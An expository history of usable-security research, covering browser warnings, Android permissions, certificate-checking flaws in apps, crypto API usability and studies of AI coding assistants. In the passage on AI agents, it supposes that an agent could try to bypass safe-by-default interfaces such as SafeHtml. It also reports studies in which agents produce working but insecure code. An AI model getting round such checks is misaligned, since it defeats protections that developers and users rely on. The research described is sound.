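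The researchers then tested eight shapes in five colours on 1,000 people. No combination was clearly best. The green lock and a shield both did well, and the researchers kept the lock because people had already learned to look for it. For HTTP they chose a black circle containing a small mark, and for serious errors a red triangle. A further 6,462 people judged the symbols with different words beside them. When the circle appeared with "http", 40% said they would feel not at all safe, compared with 58% when it appeared with "Not secure".

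Chrome 53 adopted the three symbols later in 2016. Google introduced the words for HTTP pages more slowly.

| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| October 2017 | Also when someone types into any HTTP page, and on all HTTP pages in private browsing |
| July 2018 | "Not secure" on every HTTP page |
| September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from HTTPS pages and the lock turns grey |
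| September 2023 | A symbol for settings replaces the lock |

When Google announced the first stage of labelling HTTP pages "Not secure" in Chrome, it said that people do not read a missing lock as a warning, but that they also stop noticing warnings they see too often. Nearly half of the pages people loaded in 2016 still used HTTP, so if Chrome had labelled them all at once, people would have stopped noticing the label. The stages also gave website owners time to switch to HTTPS.

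Many websites did switch to HTTPS, but Chrome's labels were only one reason. Let's Encrypt had begun to issue free certificates, and Google's search engine had favoured HTTPS sites since 2014. Chrome left no group of websites unlabelled for comparison, so how much the labels contributed to the spread of HTTPS is an open question. The link between the research and the interface is documented, since the same people tested the symbols and put them into the browser.

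As encrypted connections became normal, marking them with a sign of approval became less useful. Some companies had paid for an "extended validation" certificate, which put the company's verified name beside the lock icon. In a large field experiment, removing the name did not change most measures of users' behaviour. In surveys, the team also tested 14 variations on the display of a site's address and identity, and none significantly improved people's understanding. Chrome moved the name into a menu in September 2019.

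Chrome removed the lock icon four years later. Google said that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research had understood precisely what the icon meant, and that nearly all phishing sites by then used HTTPS and so displayed it too. The team had kept the lock in 2016 because people recognised it, but they took it to mean that a site was trustworthy, even though a fake bank could get one as easily as a real bank.

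### Android permissions

Before Felt joined Google, she and five Berkeley colleagues studied a decision Android asked people to make whenever they installed an app. A screen listed everything the app would be able to do, such as send text messages or read the address book. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android did not show the list again.

Felt, Ha and colleagues reported two studies in *Android Permissions* at SOUPS in 2012. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and observed and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory. The laboratory participants had to find and install an app on their own phones, so the researchers could watch whether they looked at the list of permissions rather than rely on their answers.

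| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Paid attention to permissions during an installation | 17% in both studies |
| Did not know that permissions existed | 42% of the laboratory group |
| Answered all three comprehension questions correctly | 3% of the survey group |
| Showed reasonable, though imperfect, comprehension | 24% of the laboratory group |
| Could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel | 20% of the laboratory group |

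The two studies found similar levels of attention, although the laboratory percentage represents only about four people. The test behind the 3% figure was harder than it looks, because it asked about fine distinctions, such as the difference between reading a calendar and changing it. For the camera permission, the correct response was to tick every option, because any app could view or change the user's photos without permission. The researchers discovered this only after writing the question. More than half the survey group claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, which suggests that people overstate their caution when asked.

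Felt and colleagues did not think the system had failed completely, because the attentive minority could protect everyone else if they mentioned suspicious permissions in their app reviews. In *How to Ask for Permission*, another paper from 2012, Felt, Egelman and three colleagues proposed that phones grant low-risk permissions automatically and show a list of permissions at installation only as a last resort.

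Android 6.0, released in October 2015, granted low-risk permissions without asking and asked users about sensitive ones, such as access to the camera or location, when an app first needed them. People could refuse one request and still use the app, and they could change their minds later in the settings.

The evidence that the Berkeley research led to Android's new permission prompts is mostly that the research came first. Felt had joined Google, but she worked on Chrome, not Android. Egelman stayed in academic research, and the CPS-VO bibliography lists him with Felt as an author of the 2018 survey of browser warnings. In its guidance for developers, Google explained the new prompts as a way to simplify installation and give people more control, and cited no study. Android's designers could also have copied the iPhone without reading any SOUPS papers. The iPhone had long asked for permission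 to use a person's location while an app was running, and in 2012 it began to do the same for contacts, calendars and photos.

Google's researchers later studied the new prompts in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017). They followed 157 people for six weeks and asked each participant for their reasons just after they had answered a prompt. Participants accepted 84% of the requests and refused about one in six. This suggests they were more selective than the old screen allowed, since refusing a permission had meant giving up the whole app. As with Microsoft's prompts in Windows Vista, the approval rate cannot show whether people approved the right requests. The same problem now arises with AI agents that ask before they act.

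### Research inside a product

In a 2016 talk at a USENIX conference, Felt described how Chrome's security team rebuilt its interface to follow the field's best practices. The team found the advice hard to follow in a browser that had more than a billion users and whose makers had other constraints and priorities.

Studies had found that people notice and obey red warnings more often, and Sunshine and colleagues had recommended red for certificate warnings. But Chrome already used red for its malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. If certificate warnings had also been red, their false alarms would have taught people to distrust the malware and phishing warnings. Yellow was the obvious second choice, but it barely met Google's contrast standards, and some people would have found text on it hard to read. The team was prepared to adjust the design if yellow worked better,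 but in the trial it did five points worse than grey.

The symbols beside the address also had to meet demands that laboratory researchers could ignore. They had to be legible on a small phone, make sense without colour because 8% of men are colour-blind, and help people who had first gone online by phone and never learned what a desktop browser's lock meant. One academic proposal would have changed the whole toolbar to show whether a connection was secure. People who tried it trusted encrypted sites more, but Felt and colleagues doubted that any browser maker would give up so much space.

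The academic work was still useful to the team because it provided ideas to try, along with survey and laboratory methods for trying them. But it usually didn't indicate which recommendation to follow when two conflicted. In the abstract for her later talk on her decade at Chrome, Felt asks where academia is ahead of industry, which papers are sitting on engineers' desks, and what remains hard to do even with Google's resources.

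Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* is a first-hand account of a similar project, a Firefox redesign with a short heading, a paragraph on what the user can do, and further details behind an "Advanced" button. Its goals for users were comprehension and adherence, terms the Chrome team had also used. Mozilla also stated a business goal, to stop people who met these errors from switching to another browser. Unlike university researchers, browser makers have to consider this risk whenever they make a warning harder to get past. Mozilla reported that it had met its goals.

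It is unclear whether Enamel still exists under that name in 2026. Chromium's page about the team was still online in December 2024, but it is poor evidence because it describes plans from about ten years earlier. Felt has become a director of engineering in charge of other Chrome teams. The work has continued. In October 2025 the Chrome Security Team announced that from October 2026 Chrome would, by default, ask people for permission before their first visit to a public website without HTTPS. Two of the signatories, Mustafa Emre Acer and Chris Thompson, had co-written the 2016 study in which the black circle was chosen for those sites.

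## Usable security for software developers, 2012–2026

A programmer who turns off the certificate check in a banking app endangers every customer who installs it, whereas someone who ignores a certificate warning in her browser mostly endangers her own account. The app's customers see no warning, because the app connects to whatever server answers. In the early 2010s, some usable-security researchers therefore began to study programmers. In this work, called developer-centred security, programmers are the users, and programming interfaces, documentation and tools have to work for them.

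Zurko and Simon counted application programmers as users as early as 1996. In October 2012, two studies presented at the same security conference indicated how many people a single kind of programming mistake could expose.

### Apps that accepted any certificate

Before an app sends a password over an encrypted connection, it should check that a trusted organisation issued the server's certificate and that the certificate names the site the app is connecting to. If the app skips the first check, it will accept a certificate that an attacker made himself. If it skips only the second, it will accept a genuine certificate that he obtained for his own site. Either way, an attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi can pose as a bank and read what its customers send.

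For *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012) searched 13,500 popular free Android apps for code that skipped these checks, and found it in 1,074 (8%). Since such code may never run, they also picked 100 apps and attacked them by hand. They succeeded with 41, capturing login details for services including bank accounts, PayPal and email. According to Google's app store, between 39.5 million and 185 million people had installed those 41 apps. The 100 apps were not a random sample, so 41% is not an estimate for apps in general.

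In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested finished apps and libraries, the ready-made code that other programs depend on. They diverted each program's connections to a laptop that posed as the real server and offered three certificates: a homemade one with the right name, a homemade one with the wrong name, and a genuine one for a different site. When a program accepted any of them, the researchers examined its code to find out why. The programs that failed included Chase's Android banking app, Amazon's library for managing rented computers, and the code that Amazon and PayPal supplied to online shops for taking payments. Shops that used PayPal's code therefore had the same flaw. The study gives no overall failure rate, so it is better evidence of how serious the problem was than of how common it was.

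Georgiev and colleagues blamed most of the failures on application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions and settings through which a program uses a library. Their clearest example came from curl, a widely used library for fetching data from servers. Amazon's payment code contained this line, in the language PHP:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

Setting curl's name check to "true" looks like an instruction to check the site's name, but the setting took a number. With 2, curl compared the name in the certificate with the name of the site. With 1, it checked only that the certificate contained some name, and PHP turns "true" into 1. The default was 2, so developers who set it to "true" turned off a comparison that was already on. PayPal's developers had set both this check and curl's other certificate check to "false" in an earlier version. In April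 2012 they tried to repair the code by changing both settings to "true", which left the name comparison off.

Better documentation would have solved only part of the problem. The manual for one of Python's standard modules warned in a bright pink box that the module did not validate certificates, and developers of high-security applications used it anyway. In their 2012 study, Georgiev and colleagues also found developers who had turned validation off on purpose, which a clearer interface alone cannot prevent. The researchers inferred the developers' misunderstandings from the code, without asking the developers.

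Fahl and his colleagues did ask some developers, and concluded in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013) that the causes were "not simply careless developers" but also the way developers had to work. For example, a developer's test server often has a self-signed certificate, which a correct app will reject. To keep working, she adds code that accepts any certificate, then forgets to remove it before release.

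### Where Android developers looked for answers

Some of the developers Fahl's team interviewed had pasted the vulnerable code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Fahl, Michelle Mazurek, Yasemin Acar, then a doctoral student at Saarland University, and others tested whether the site made code less secure. They presented the study in 2016, and Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described it in a magazine for security practitioners.

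They first surveyed 295 developers with apps in Google's store. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said that they solved such problems much as they solved any other, usually with a search engine or Stack Overflow. The researchers then brought 54 people in the United States and Germany into a laboratory, most of them students, and had them add four features to an unfinished app that recorded where its user spent time. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each:

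- connect securely to a server whose certificate had the wrong name;
- let other apps by the same developer, but no one else's, use part of the app;
- store the user's login name and password on the phone;
- make a button dial a customer support number.

Each feature had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. The button, for instance, could open the phone's dialler with the number filled in, which needs no permission, or place the call itself, which needs permission to make calls. The instructions did not mention security. One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a third only two books, and the fourth could use anything.

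| Source allowed | Tasks attempted | Working solutions graded for security | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 52 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Two books | 56 | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 52 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 56 | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups produced the same number of secure solutions, 18 each, but the Stack Overflow group produced 14 more insecure ones, on tasks where people with the official documentation would often have produced nothing. The usual summary is that Stack Overflow helps people write code that works but makes it less secure, and both differences were statistically significant. In a real job, though, a developer who has produced nothing keeps looking. The free-choice group seems to have done this, since they read the official pages first and many pasted something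 from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

Participants restricted to the official documentation or the books could often explain the secure solution but not write it. One said, "I almost have it, but I don't know where to put the permission." Stack Overflow had code ready to paste. Of the 41 relevant discussions that participants opened, 20 contained working code, and in ten of those all of the code was insecure. Posters mentioned the risk in only three of those ten. Some participants used code they knew was insecure, including one who called a piece of code "a very bad idea."

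Only four of the 54 participants searched for the word "secure" or "security". The 14 professional programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their working code was no more secure. The sample is small, and participants probably pasted more code because of the time limit, though deadlines have the same effect at work.

The habit was also visible outside the laboratory. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger et al., 2017) found security-related code that matched code on Stack Overflow in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps, and 97.9% of the apps with matches contained at least one insecure snippet. A match does not prove that the developer took the code from the site, since the developer and the person who posted it might both have copied it from somewhere else. But matches in so many apps make it unlikely that the laboratory participants were unusual.

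### Five libraries for encryption in Python

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether simpler cryptographic interfaces gave better results. They emailed more than 52,000 Python programmers whose addresses they found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 256 finished the study without pay and gave usable answers. Three-quarters of them programmed as part of their main job.

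Participants imagined they were writing an app for volunteers who gather evidence of pollution or human trafficking in dangerous places, where someone might seize their devices. The researchers assigned each participant one of five encryption libraries and one of two sets of tasks. In the symmetric set, participants had to create a single key for encrypting and decrypting, store it in a password-protected file, and use it to encrypt and decrypt some text. The asymmetric set had equivalent tasks, with a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, and also required participants to validate a certificate.

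Developers of three of the libraries claimed to have made them easy to use. The table compares each library's odds of success on the symmetric tasks, meaning successes per failure, with those of PyCrypto, then the most popular of the five. If half of the solutions with one library are secure, its odds are one to one. If another library's odds are 19 times as high, 95% of the solutions with it are secure.

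| Library | Claimed to be easy to use | Odds that the code worked | Odds that working code was secure | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 (could be chance) | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (could be chance) | 19 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (could be chance) | 11 | 67.2 |

All three simplified libraries led to more secure code. But Keyczar, which had the best security result, was close to unusable. Its users produced only 23 working solutions across both sets of tasks, of which 18 were secure. Its documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples. Acar and colleagues concluded that documentation, especially working examples, mattered more than simplicity in whether people could produce working code. They did not vary the documentation separately,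 so this conclusion rests on comparisons of whole libraries and on what participants said.

Code examples also affected security. Eleven people using PyCrypto chose DES, an old and breakable cipher, and nine of them cited blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. Users of cryptography.io had a good official example of how to turn a password into a key. It used a salt, a random value that gives two people with the same password different keys, but it did not explain why the salt had to be random, and some participants replaced it with a fixed one.

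Certificate validation was by far the hardest task. Only 22.4% of attempts worked and none was secure, five years after the studies that found the same mistake in banking and payment software. This was partly because PyCrypto could not validate certificates at all and two of the simplified libraries required workarounds. In almost 20% of cases across all tasks, participants thought their code was secure when it was not, so they had no reason to ask for help.

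More than 1,500 people agreed to take part, and those assigned M2Crypto or Keyczar were more likely to give up. Those who stayed were therefore probably more able or persistent than the people who stayed with other libraries, so M2Crypto and Keyczar may be even harder to use than the results suggest.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such tests. In *How Usable are Rust Cryptography APIs?*, Mindermann reports an experiment in which 28 students did better with the library that the researchers had judged less usable beforehand. Other researchers studied questions that developers had asked in public. *Usability Smells* (Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid, 2019), presented at SOUPS, identified 16 kinds of difficulty in more than 2,400 Stack Overflow questions about seven encryption libraries.

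The institutions described earlier contributed to these experiments. Mazurek had trained at Carnegie Mellon under the NSF doctoral grant. Simson Garfinkel, who taught a tutorial at the first SOUPS, was working at NIST when he co-wrote the Python study, and the University of Maryland lists NIST among the sponsors of the Android study. Training and public money therefore have documented links to the research, but not yet to any change in what programmers use.

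### Making the secure call the shortest one

Two of the Python libraries show how much an interface can decide on the programmer's behalf. Here is the shortest way to encrypt a message with each, once the program has a key:

```python
# PyCrypto
secret = AES.new(key).encrypt(message)

# cryptography.io
secret = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)
```

The first line uses AES, a good cipher, insecurely. AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and by default PyCrypto encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks give identical results. If a company encrypted its payroll this way, with one salary in each block, a thief could not read the salaries but could see which employees earned the same. To avoid this, the programmer has to know that the problem exists, choose another mode, and supply a fresh random value for each message. She also has to add a separate check for tampering. Each step adds code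 and another opportunity for mistakes.

In the second line, the library chooses the cipher and the mode, generates the random value, and attaches a code that reveals tampering. The call has no setting that weakens any of this. Programmers who need something unusual can still use the lower-level functions, in a section called "hazmat", for hazardous materials. Users of cryptography.io wrote secure code on the symmetric tasks, which they could mostly do with the simple functions, but did much worse on the asymmetric tasks, which required the hazmat section. Because the library and documentation project were the same for both, this is some of the best evidence in the study that simplicity itself matters, although the tasks also differed.

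A library can also reject the dangerous call. PyCryptodome, which began as a copy of PyCrypto and has largely replaced it, requires programmers to specify a mode, so the first line above now fails with an error. Programmers can still use the insecure mode, but only by naming it.

### What libraries and platforms changed

The quickest response to the 2012 studies came from curl. On 24 October, about a week after the conference, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told the project's mailing list about the paper and its "charming remark" that curl's interface was "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012) understood the whole complaint to be about one setting that took three values instead of two. The next version, released on 20 November, rejected the value 1 and left the setting unchanged. Because the default was 2, a shop whose payment code said "true" became safe when someone updated curl,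 even if the payment code stayed the same. Since 2019 curl has treated 1 as 2.

The note accompanying the 2012 change cited the research team's findings as the reason. Almost no change to an end-user warning has as strong a documented link to research. The curl setting had worked the old way for about a decade, which suggests that it would not have changed that month without the paper.

Android's response took longer. In 2013 Fahl and colleagues proposed that app developers write no certificate-checking code and leave the checking to the operating system. Developers who needed something different would specify it in a settings file. Fahl and colleagues tested the design on the 13,500 apps from the earlier study and found that it worked for all of them. Other researchers proposed a similar file that could include looser rules for apps marked as test versions. These rules applied only while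 the app was marked that way, so nobody had to remember to remove them.

Android 7.0, released in 2016, introduced a settings file called the Network Security Configuration that does much of this. A developer can list an extra certificate to trust for her test server, and Android ignores that entry in the released app. She can also pin a certificate, which means that the app will accept only that one or others issued under it. OWASP's *Android Network Communication* includes an example with a few lines of settings where developers had previously needed code. Google also tightened the defaults for developers who write no file:

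- apps built for Android 7.0 or later do not trust certificate issuers that the phone's owner has added, according to Y-Security's *Testing Network Communication*, so an attacker gains less by persuading someone to install one;
- from Android 9, the system blocks unencrypted web traffic, though LAC's *Network Communication Requirements* points out that an app can still send it in several ways.

Google's app store also started to reject some apps. From July 2016, for example, it refused those containing known vulnerable versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

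Google's changes closely resemble the academic proposals, but the company does not seem to have credited them. Chad Brubaker, the Google engineer who announced Android 7.0's certificate changes, had written a 2014 paper on testing certificate checks with two researchers who had helped write *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*. Google's engineers therefore almost certainly knew the research, but this does not show that they acted on it. They also had their own evidence of the problem from the apps in the store.

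Google reported in December 2019 that 80% of Android apps, and 90% of those built for Android 9 or later, encrypted all their traffic by default. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2021), Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues examined 1,335,322 apps and found 99,212 settings files. Of the apps with their own settings, 88.87% were less secure than they would have been with the defaults, and only 0.67% pinned a certificate. But more than 92% of all the apps had no file and kept the defaults, so the problem is smaller than it looks from these percentages. When the defaults are already strict, developers mostly write a file because the defaults have got in their way.

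The old mistake of breaking certificate checking is now harder to excuse. Fahl's 2013 design would have prevented developers from doing so, accidentally or deliberately, but Android still lets them write their own checking code. Oltrogge and colleagues found vulnerable code in 5,511 of 15,000 recent apps. Some of that code may never run, so the figure is not comparable with the number of apps that Fahl's team broke into by hand. Oltrogge's team also submitted vulnerable apps to Google's store and found that its safeguards did not reliably stop them. A secure default protected developers who kept it but did little for those who had a reason to write their own checking code.

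The encryption libraries PyNaCl and cryptography.io, by contrast, existed before anyone tested them on programmers. PyNaCl is based on NaCl, which academic cryptographers designed to spare programmers dangerous choices, and volunteers built cryptography.io. The 2017 experiment helped to show that the designers were right about simplicity, but they did not get the idea from it. Google developed Keyczar but has since abandoned it and directs its users to Tink, which it released in 2018 with the same aim and fuller documentation. Tink's only apparent connection to the experiment is that its public release came afterward.

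### Google's internal interfaces

Inside a company, security engineers can go further and forbid the old interface. Google did this to prevent cross-site scripting. In this attack, someone posts a comment containing a small program, the website inserts the comment into a page, and the program runs in the browser of everyone who views it. The standard defence is to convert special characters in the comment to harmless text before displaying it. But a large site inserts text in thousands of places, and a programmer who forgets the conversion in one of them leaves the site vulnerable.

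In *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), Christoph Kern of Google described interfaces that do not rely on programmers remembering to make content safe. The function that inserts content into a page accepts only a special type of value, SafeHtml, not ordinary text. The approved ways to create a SafeHtml value all make the content harmless first. If a programmer passes a visitor's comment directly to the page, the program does not compile. A few security specialists review the exceptions, so they examine a small amount of code instead of every page.

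Google has since reported that hundreds of its web applications built in this way together average fewer than one cross-site scripting flaw a year. These are the company's own figures, without a comparison group. Google pays outsiders to find such flaws, so a fall in reports is unlikely to mean that fewer people were looking. An earlier academic comparison of two web applications built with different frameworks, cited by Acar and colleagues, also found that automatic protections improved security and that programmers readily forgot protections they had to apply by hand.

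The Android team has applied the same principle in choosing programming languages. In C and C++, a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take over a program. The language Rust prevents most such mistakes and requires developers to mark code that could still contain them as "unsafe". As Google wrote more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to less than 20% in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

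These results are larger than any from the academic experiments, and they came mainly from internal engineering. As at Chrome, the people who studied the problem could also change the product. But readers can learn little from Google's figures about how programmers experienced the change or which documentation helped them. The experiments with volunteers were a good way to find that out. And makers of open-source software cannot impose a new interface on people who are free to keep using the old one. Georgiev and colleagues had found that many programs were still not using the corrected version of one popular Java library years after its release.

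### Writing code with AI assistants

Programmers now ask AI assistants many of the questions they used to ask on Stack Overflow. An assistant tailors its answer to the programmer's code, but the answer usually comes without comments from other programmers, who might have objected to it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting and decrypting text. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 could not. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Among those who used the assistant, people who trusted it less and put more work into rewording their requests wrote more secure code. Dan Boneh, one of the researchers, had also worked on the 2012 study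 of certificate checks.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found much less cause for concern. The researchers asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. The two results are compatible because the shopping list task tested careful handling of memory, whereas many of Perry's tasks, like the Android tasks, depended on knowing which of several working solutions was safe. Both experiments used small samples and assistants that are now several generations old.

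Later interviews suggest that distrust alone does not change developers' behaviour much. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), including Fahl, Patnaik and Rashid, interviewed 27 software professionals and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Many people said they distrusted and checked code from AI assistants, but they still used the assistants for security-critical work. They may also have overstated how much they checked, as many Android users had overstated their caution about permissions.

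By 2025 programmers could also hand a whole task to a coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on its own. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. In the best-known result, 61% of the solutions from an agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet worked, but only 10.5% were both working and secure. The researchers had chosen features that human programmers originally implemented insecurely, so the tasks were unusually difficult to do securely, and the human success rate was close to zero by design. Stronger models have appeared since. The Android experiment also showed a gap between working and secure code, for a similar reason. The project tests that an agent runs show whether a feature works, but they seldom check whether someone could attack it.

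Interfaces that reject unsafe code should also help here. If an agent passes a visitor's comment straight to a page that accepts only SafeHtml, the program fails to compile, and the agent gets an error it can act on. This is an inference from how the interfaces work, and the agent could still try to bypass them, like the developers who wrote their own certificate checks.

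## What the field's studies of itself show about follow-on work, 2016–2026

Most of the experiments on programmers appeared at general security conferences rather than at SOUPS, but SOUPS has grown too. According to the chairs' message for its twentieth meeting, SOUPS (2024), it became an independent body in 2016 and has since relied on USENIX for hosting and administration. It first met alongside USENIX's main security conference in 2018 and was still doing so in 2024. Volunteers still run it, under a steering committee whose members serve three-year terms.

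In 2024 the SOUPS referees accepted 33 of 156 papers, or 21%. USENIX lists five speakers for that year's anniversary panel, and three of them (Lorrie Cranor, Simson Garfinkel and Mary Ellen Zurko) had organised, taught at or refereed for the first SOUPS. The next meeting was in Seattle on 10–12 August 2025. The August 2026 programme included a workshop on how the field's research could have more effect outside universities.

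*Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (Chen and Yan, 2025) gives running totals of SOUPS papers, from which the yearly numbers can be calculated. SOUPS published 10 papers in 2005, 22 in 2016 and 36 in 2021, and the yearly number has stayed close to 36 since.

Much of the growth in usable security has been outside SOUPS. In *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) mention a review by Hasegawa and colleagues of 715 papers on usable security and privacy. SOUPS had published only 402 papers by 2023, so at least 313 of the 715 must have appeared elsewhere. For *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched 13 venues for replication studies. These included four leading general security conferences; CHI, which now has a subcommittee for privacy and security papers; and USEC and EuroUSEC, two workshops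 devoted to usable security. Nobody seems to have counted the papers at all these venues year by year, so it is unclear how fast the field has grown.

### Citations and co-authors

Chen and Yan compared SOUPS with Financial Cryptography, another security conference that began with a narrow subject and encouraged work across disciplines. They took titles and authors from the dblp bibliography and citation counts from Google Scholar.

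| | SOUPS, 2005–2023 | Financial Cryptography, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 402 | 651 |
| Authors | 1,069 | 1,373 |
| Average citations per paper | 95.94 | 77.70 |
| Average authors per paper | 4.24 | 3.05 |
| Share of authors in the largest co-author network | 51.73% | 41.95% |

Chen and Yan built co-author networks by connecting any two people who had written a conference paper together. The largest SOUPS network has 553 members, each linked to all the others through a chain of co-authors. In 2005 the largest network included only 10 of the 45 authors. It gained 110 members in 2023, when only 100 people published at SOUPS for the first time, so some earlier authors must have joined it when separate groups began to work together.

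This is good evidence that SOUPS authors now form a community, but the 51.73% needs careful interpretation. A paper with five authors connects all five, so larger teams make a network more connected even if nobody looks for collaborators outside their own laboratory. That may explain part of the difference from Financial Cryptography. The network is also cumulative, so someone who published once in 2006 and then left the field still counts as a member.

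The five researchers with the most co-authors at SOUPS have all worked or trained at Carnegie Mellon, the symposium's first home. They are Cranor with 73, Alessandro Acquisti with 50, Lujo Bauer with 48, Michelle Mazurek with 40 and Nicolas Christin with 37.

Neither measure tracks whether anyone outside research used the work. The most-cited SOUPS paper, the 2012 study of Android permissions, has 1,507 citations, but its influence on Android is uncertain. Dynamic Security Skins, the 2005 design that used personal images to expose fake websites, is second with 803, and no major browser seems to have adopted it. Anti-Phishing Phil, the game from the Carnegie Mellon project that led to Wombat, is third with 786. Of these last two papers, only Anti-Phishing Phil has a documented link to a product that many organisations bought.

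Citations come mostly from people who write papers. A researcher may cite a study to build on it, criticise it or fill out a list of related work, and all of these citations count equally. An engineer who changes a product after reading the study usually has no reason to publish anything. For example, curl's developers credited the 2012 certificate study in a note, which is not the sort of document that Google Scholar counts. Co-authorship is an even weaker measure of adoption, since researchers can write many papers together that no company reads.

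### What happened to 129 suggestions

Researchers often suggest future work in their papers. A later study that carries out such a suggestion is better evidence of influence than a citation, which may be only a passing mention. Suray and colleagues checked how often later researchers had followed the suggestions in the 27 papers from SOUPS 2019, which had been out for more than four years.

The first author, a master's student, read the 27 papers and marked every suggestion for future research, finding 129 in 26 of the papers. The team then found 1,484 citations of the 27 papers on Google Scholar. After excluding duplicates, publications in other languages and those they could not obtain, they had 978 citing publications. For each one, the first author read the title, the abstract and the passage that cited the SOUPS paper, and looked further only when in doubt. A publication counted if it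 carried out a suggestion, with at most minor differences, and its authors acknowledged the suggestion.

Seven publications met both conditions, and together they carried out eight suggestions from five of the SOUPS papers. One suggestion, from a usability study of two-factor authentication, was to study a broader population. Kruzikova and colleagues later studied smartphone users aged 26 to 82, and explained that earlier studies, including the two-factor study, had relied on small or student samples.

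Eight of the 129 suggestions, or 6%, were carried out. This is a better measure than seven out of 978, because most papers cite dozens of others for background and one study is enough to carry out a suggestion. The rate also varied by kind of suggestion. A suggestion could be of more than one kind, so the columns below add up to more than 129 and eight.

| Kind of suggestion | Made | Carried out and acknowledged |
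|---|---|---|
| Pursue a new topic or goal | 49 | 0 |
| Find out whether some factor affects the result | 34 | 3 |
| Extend or improve the method | 24 | 4 |
| Use the findings when designing later studies | 12 | 2 |
| Study different people | 11 | 3 |
| Use a method that the paper contributed | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are small, but people seem to have taken up only the modest suggestions. Many of the 129 would have been hard to act on. Thirty-one gave neither an objective nor a method, and another 31 had an objective too large for a single study, such as finding new ways for apps to make money that would keep them as accessible as free apps without the risks of targeted advertising. Suray and colleagues suspect that some authors are deliberately vague to keep their best ideas for themselves. For eight suggestions, the authors said they intended to do the work themselves, but none of these is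 among the eight that counted.

The low total does not mean that little follow-on work occurred, because the team deliberately left out most kinds of it:

- studies on the same subject as a suggestion that did not acknowledge it, which were the most common kind;
- replications, unless the original paper had suggested one and the later authors acknowledged this;
- similar studies that two teams had carried out at the same time without knowing of each other;
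- papers that reused a method;
- papers that built on the earlier results in some other way.

Excluding reused methods affects the table most. One SOUPS paper introduced SA-6, a set of survey questions for measuring attitudes to security, and listed research questions it might help answer. Several later papers used SA-6. Most people would call that follow-on work, but the count excludes it.

The acknowledgement requirement is also hard to apply. Murthy and colleagues studied how older adults in India rely on other people for help with security. Their paper counted because it cited an earlier finding that people in India approach security more socially than people in the United States. The citation acknowledges the finding more than the suggestion, so a stricter reader might have rejected the paper, while a more lenient one might have accepted some of the papers on similar subjects. One person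 made most of these decisions, although the team discussed difficult cases.

The study is therefore decent evidence that researchers seldom choose their next project from another paper's suggestions, but weak evidence about how much they learn from the rest of the paper. It also covers only publications, so Suray and colleagues would not have found out if a browser team had acted on advice from one of the 27 papers without writing about it.

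### Did inviting replications produce them?

A replication tests an earlier study's question again, with the same method or a changed one. Replications are unusually easy to identify as follow-on work because they have to name the study they repeat. SOUPS included replications in its list of topics in 2016 and described three kinds in its 2017 call for papers. The current call asks for replications of important findings, with titles that begin with "Replication:". SOUPS is a rare case in which an institution asked for a particular kind of follow-on work and someone later counted the results.

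Mack and colleagues searched the 13 venues for papers from 2016 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained words related to "replicate", "reproduce" or "repeat". The search returned 1,232 papers, most of which used the words in some other sense. They read 36 in detail and identified 24 replications of studies with human participants, including one they found only because another paper mentioned it.

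| Venue | Invitation in the call for papers | Replications, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SOUPS | From 2016, with details from 2017 | 11 |
| CHI | None for privacy and security papers | 6 |
| USEC and EuroUSEC | From 2016 or earlier | 3 |
| USENIX Security | From 2024 | 1, in 2021 |
| CCS, PETS and a workshop at EuroS&P | None found | 1 each |

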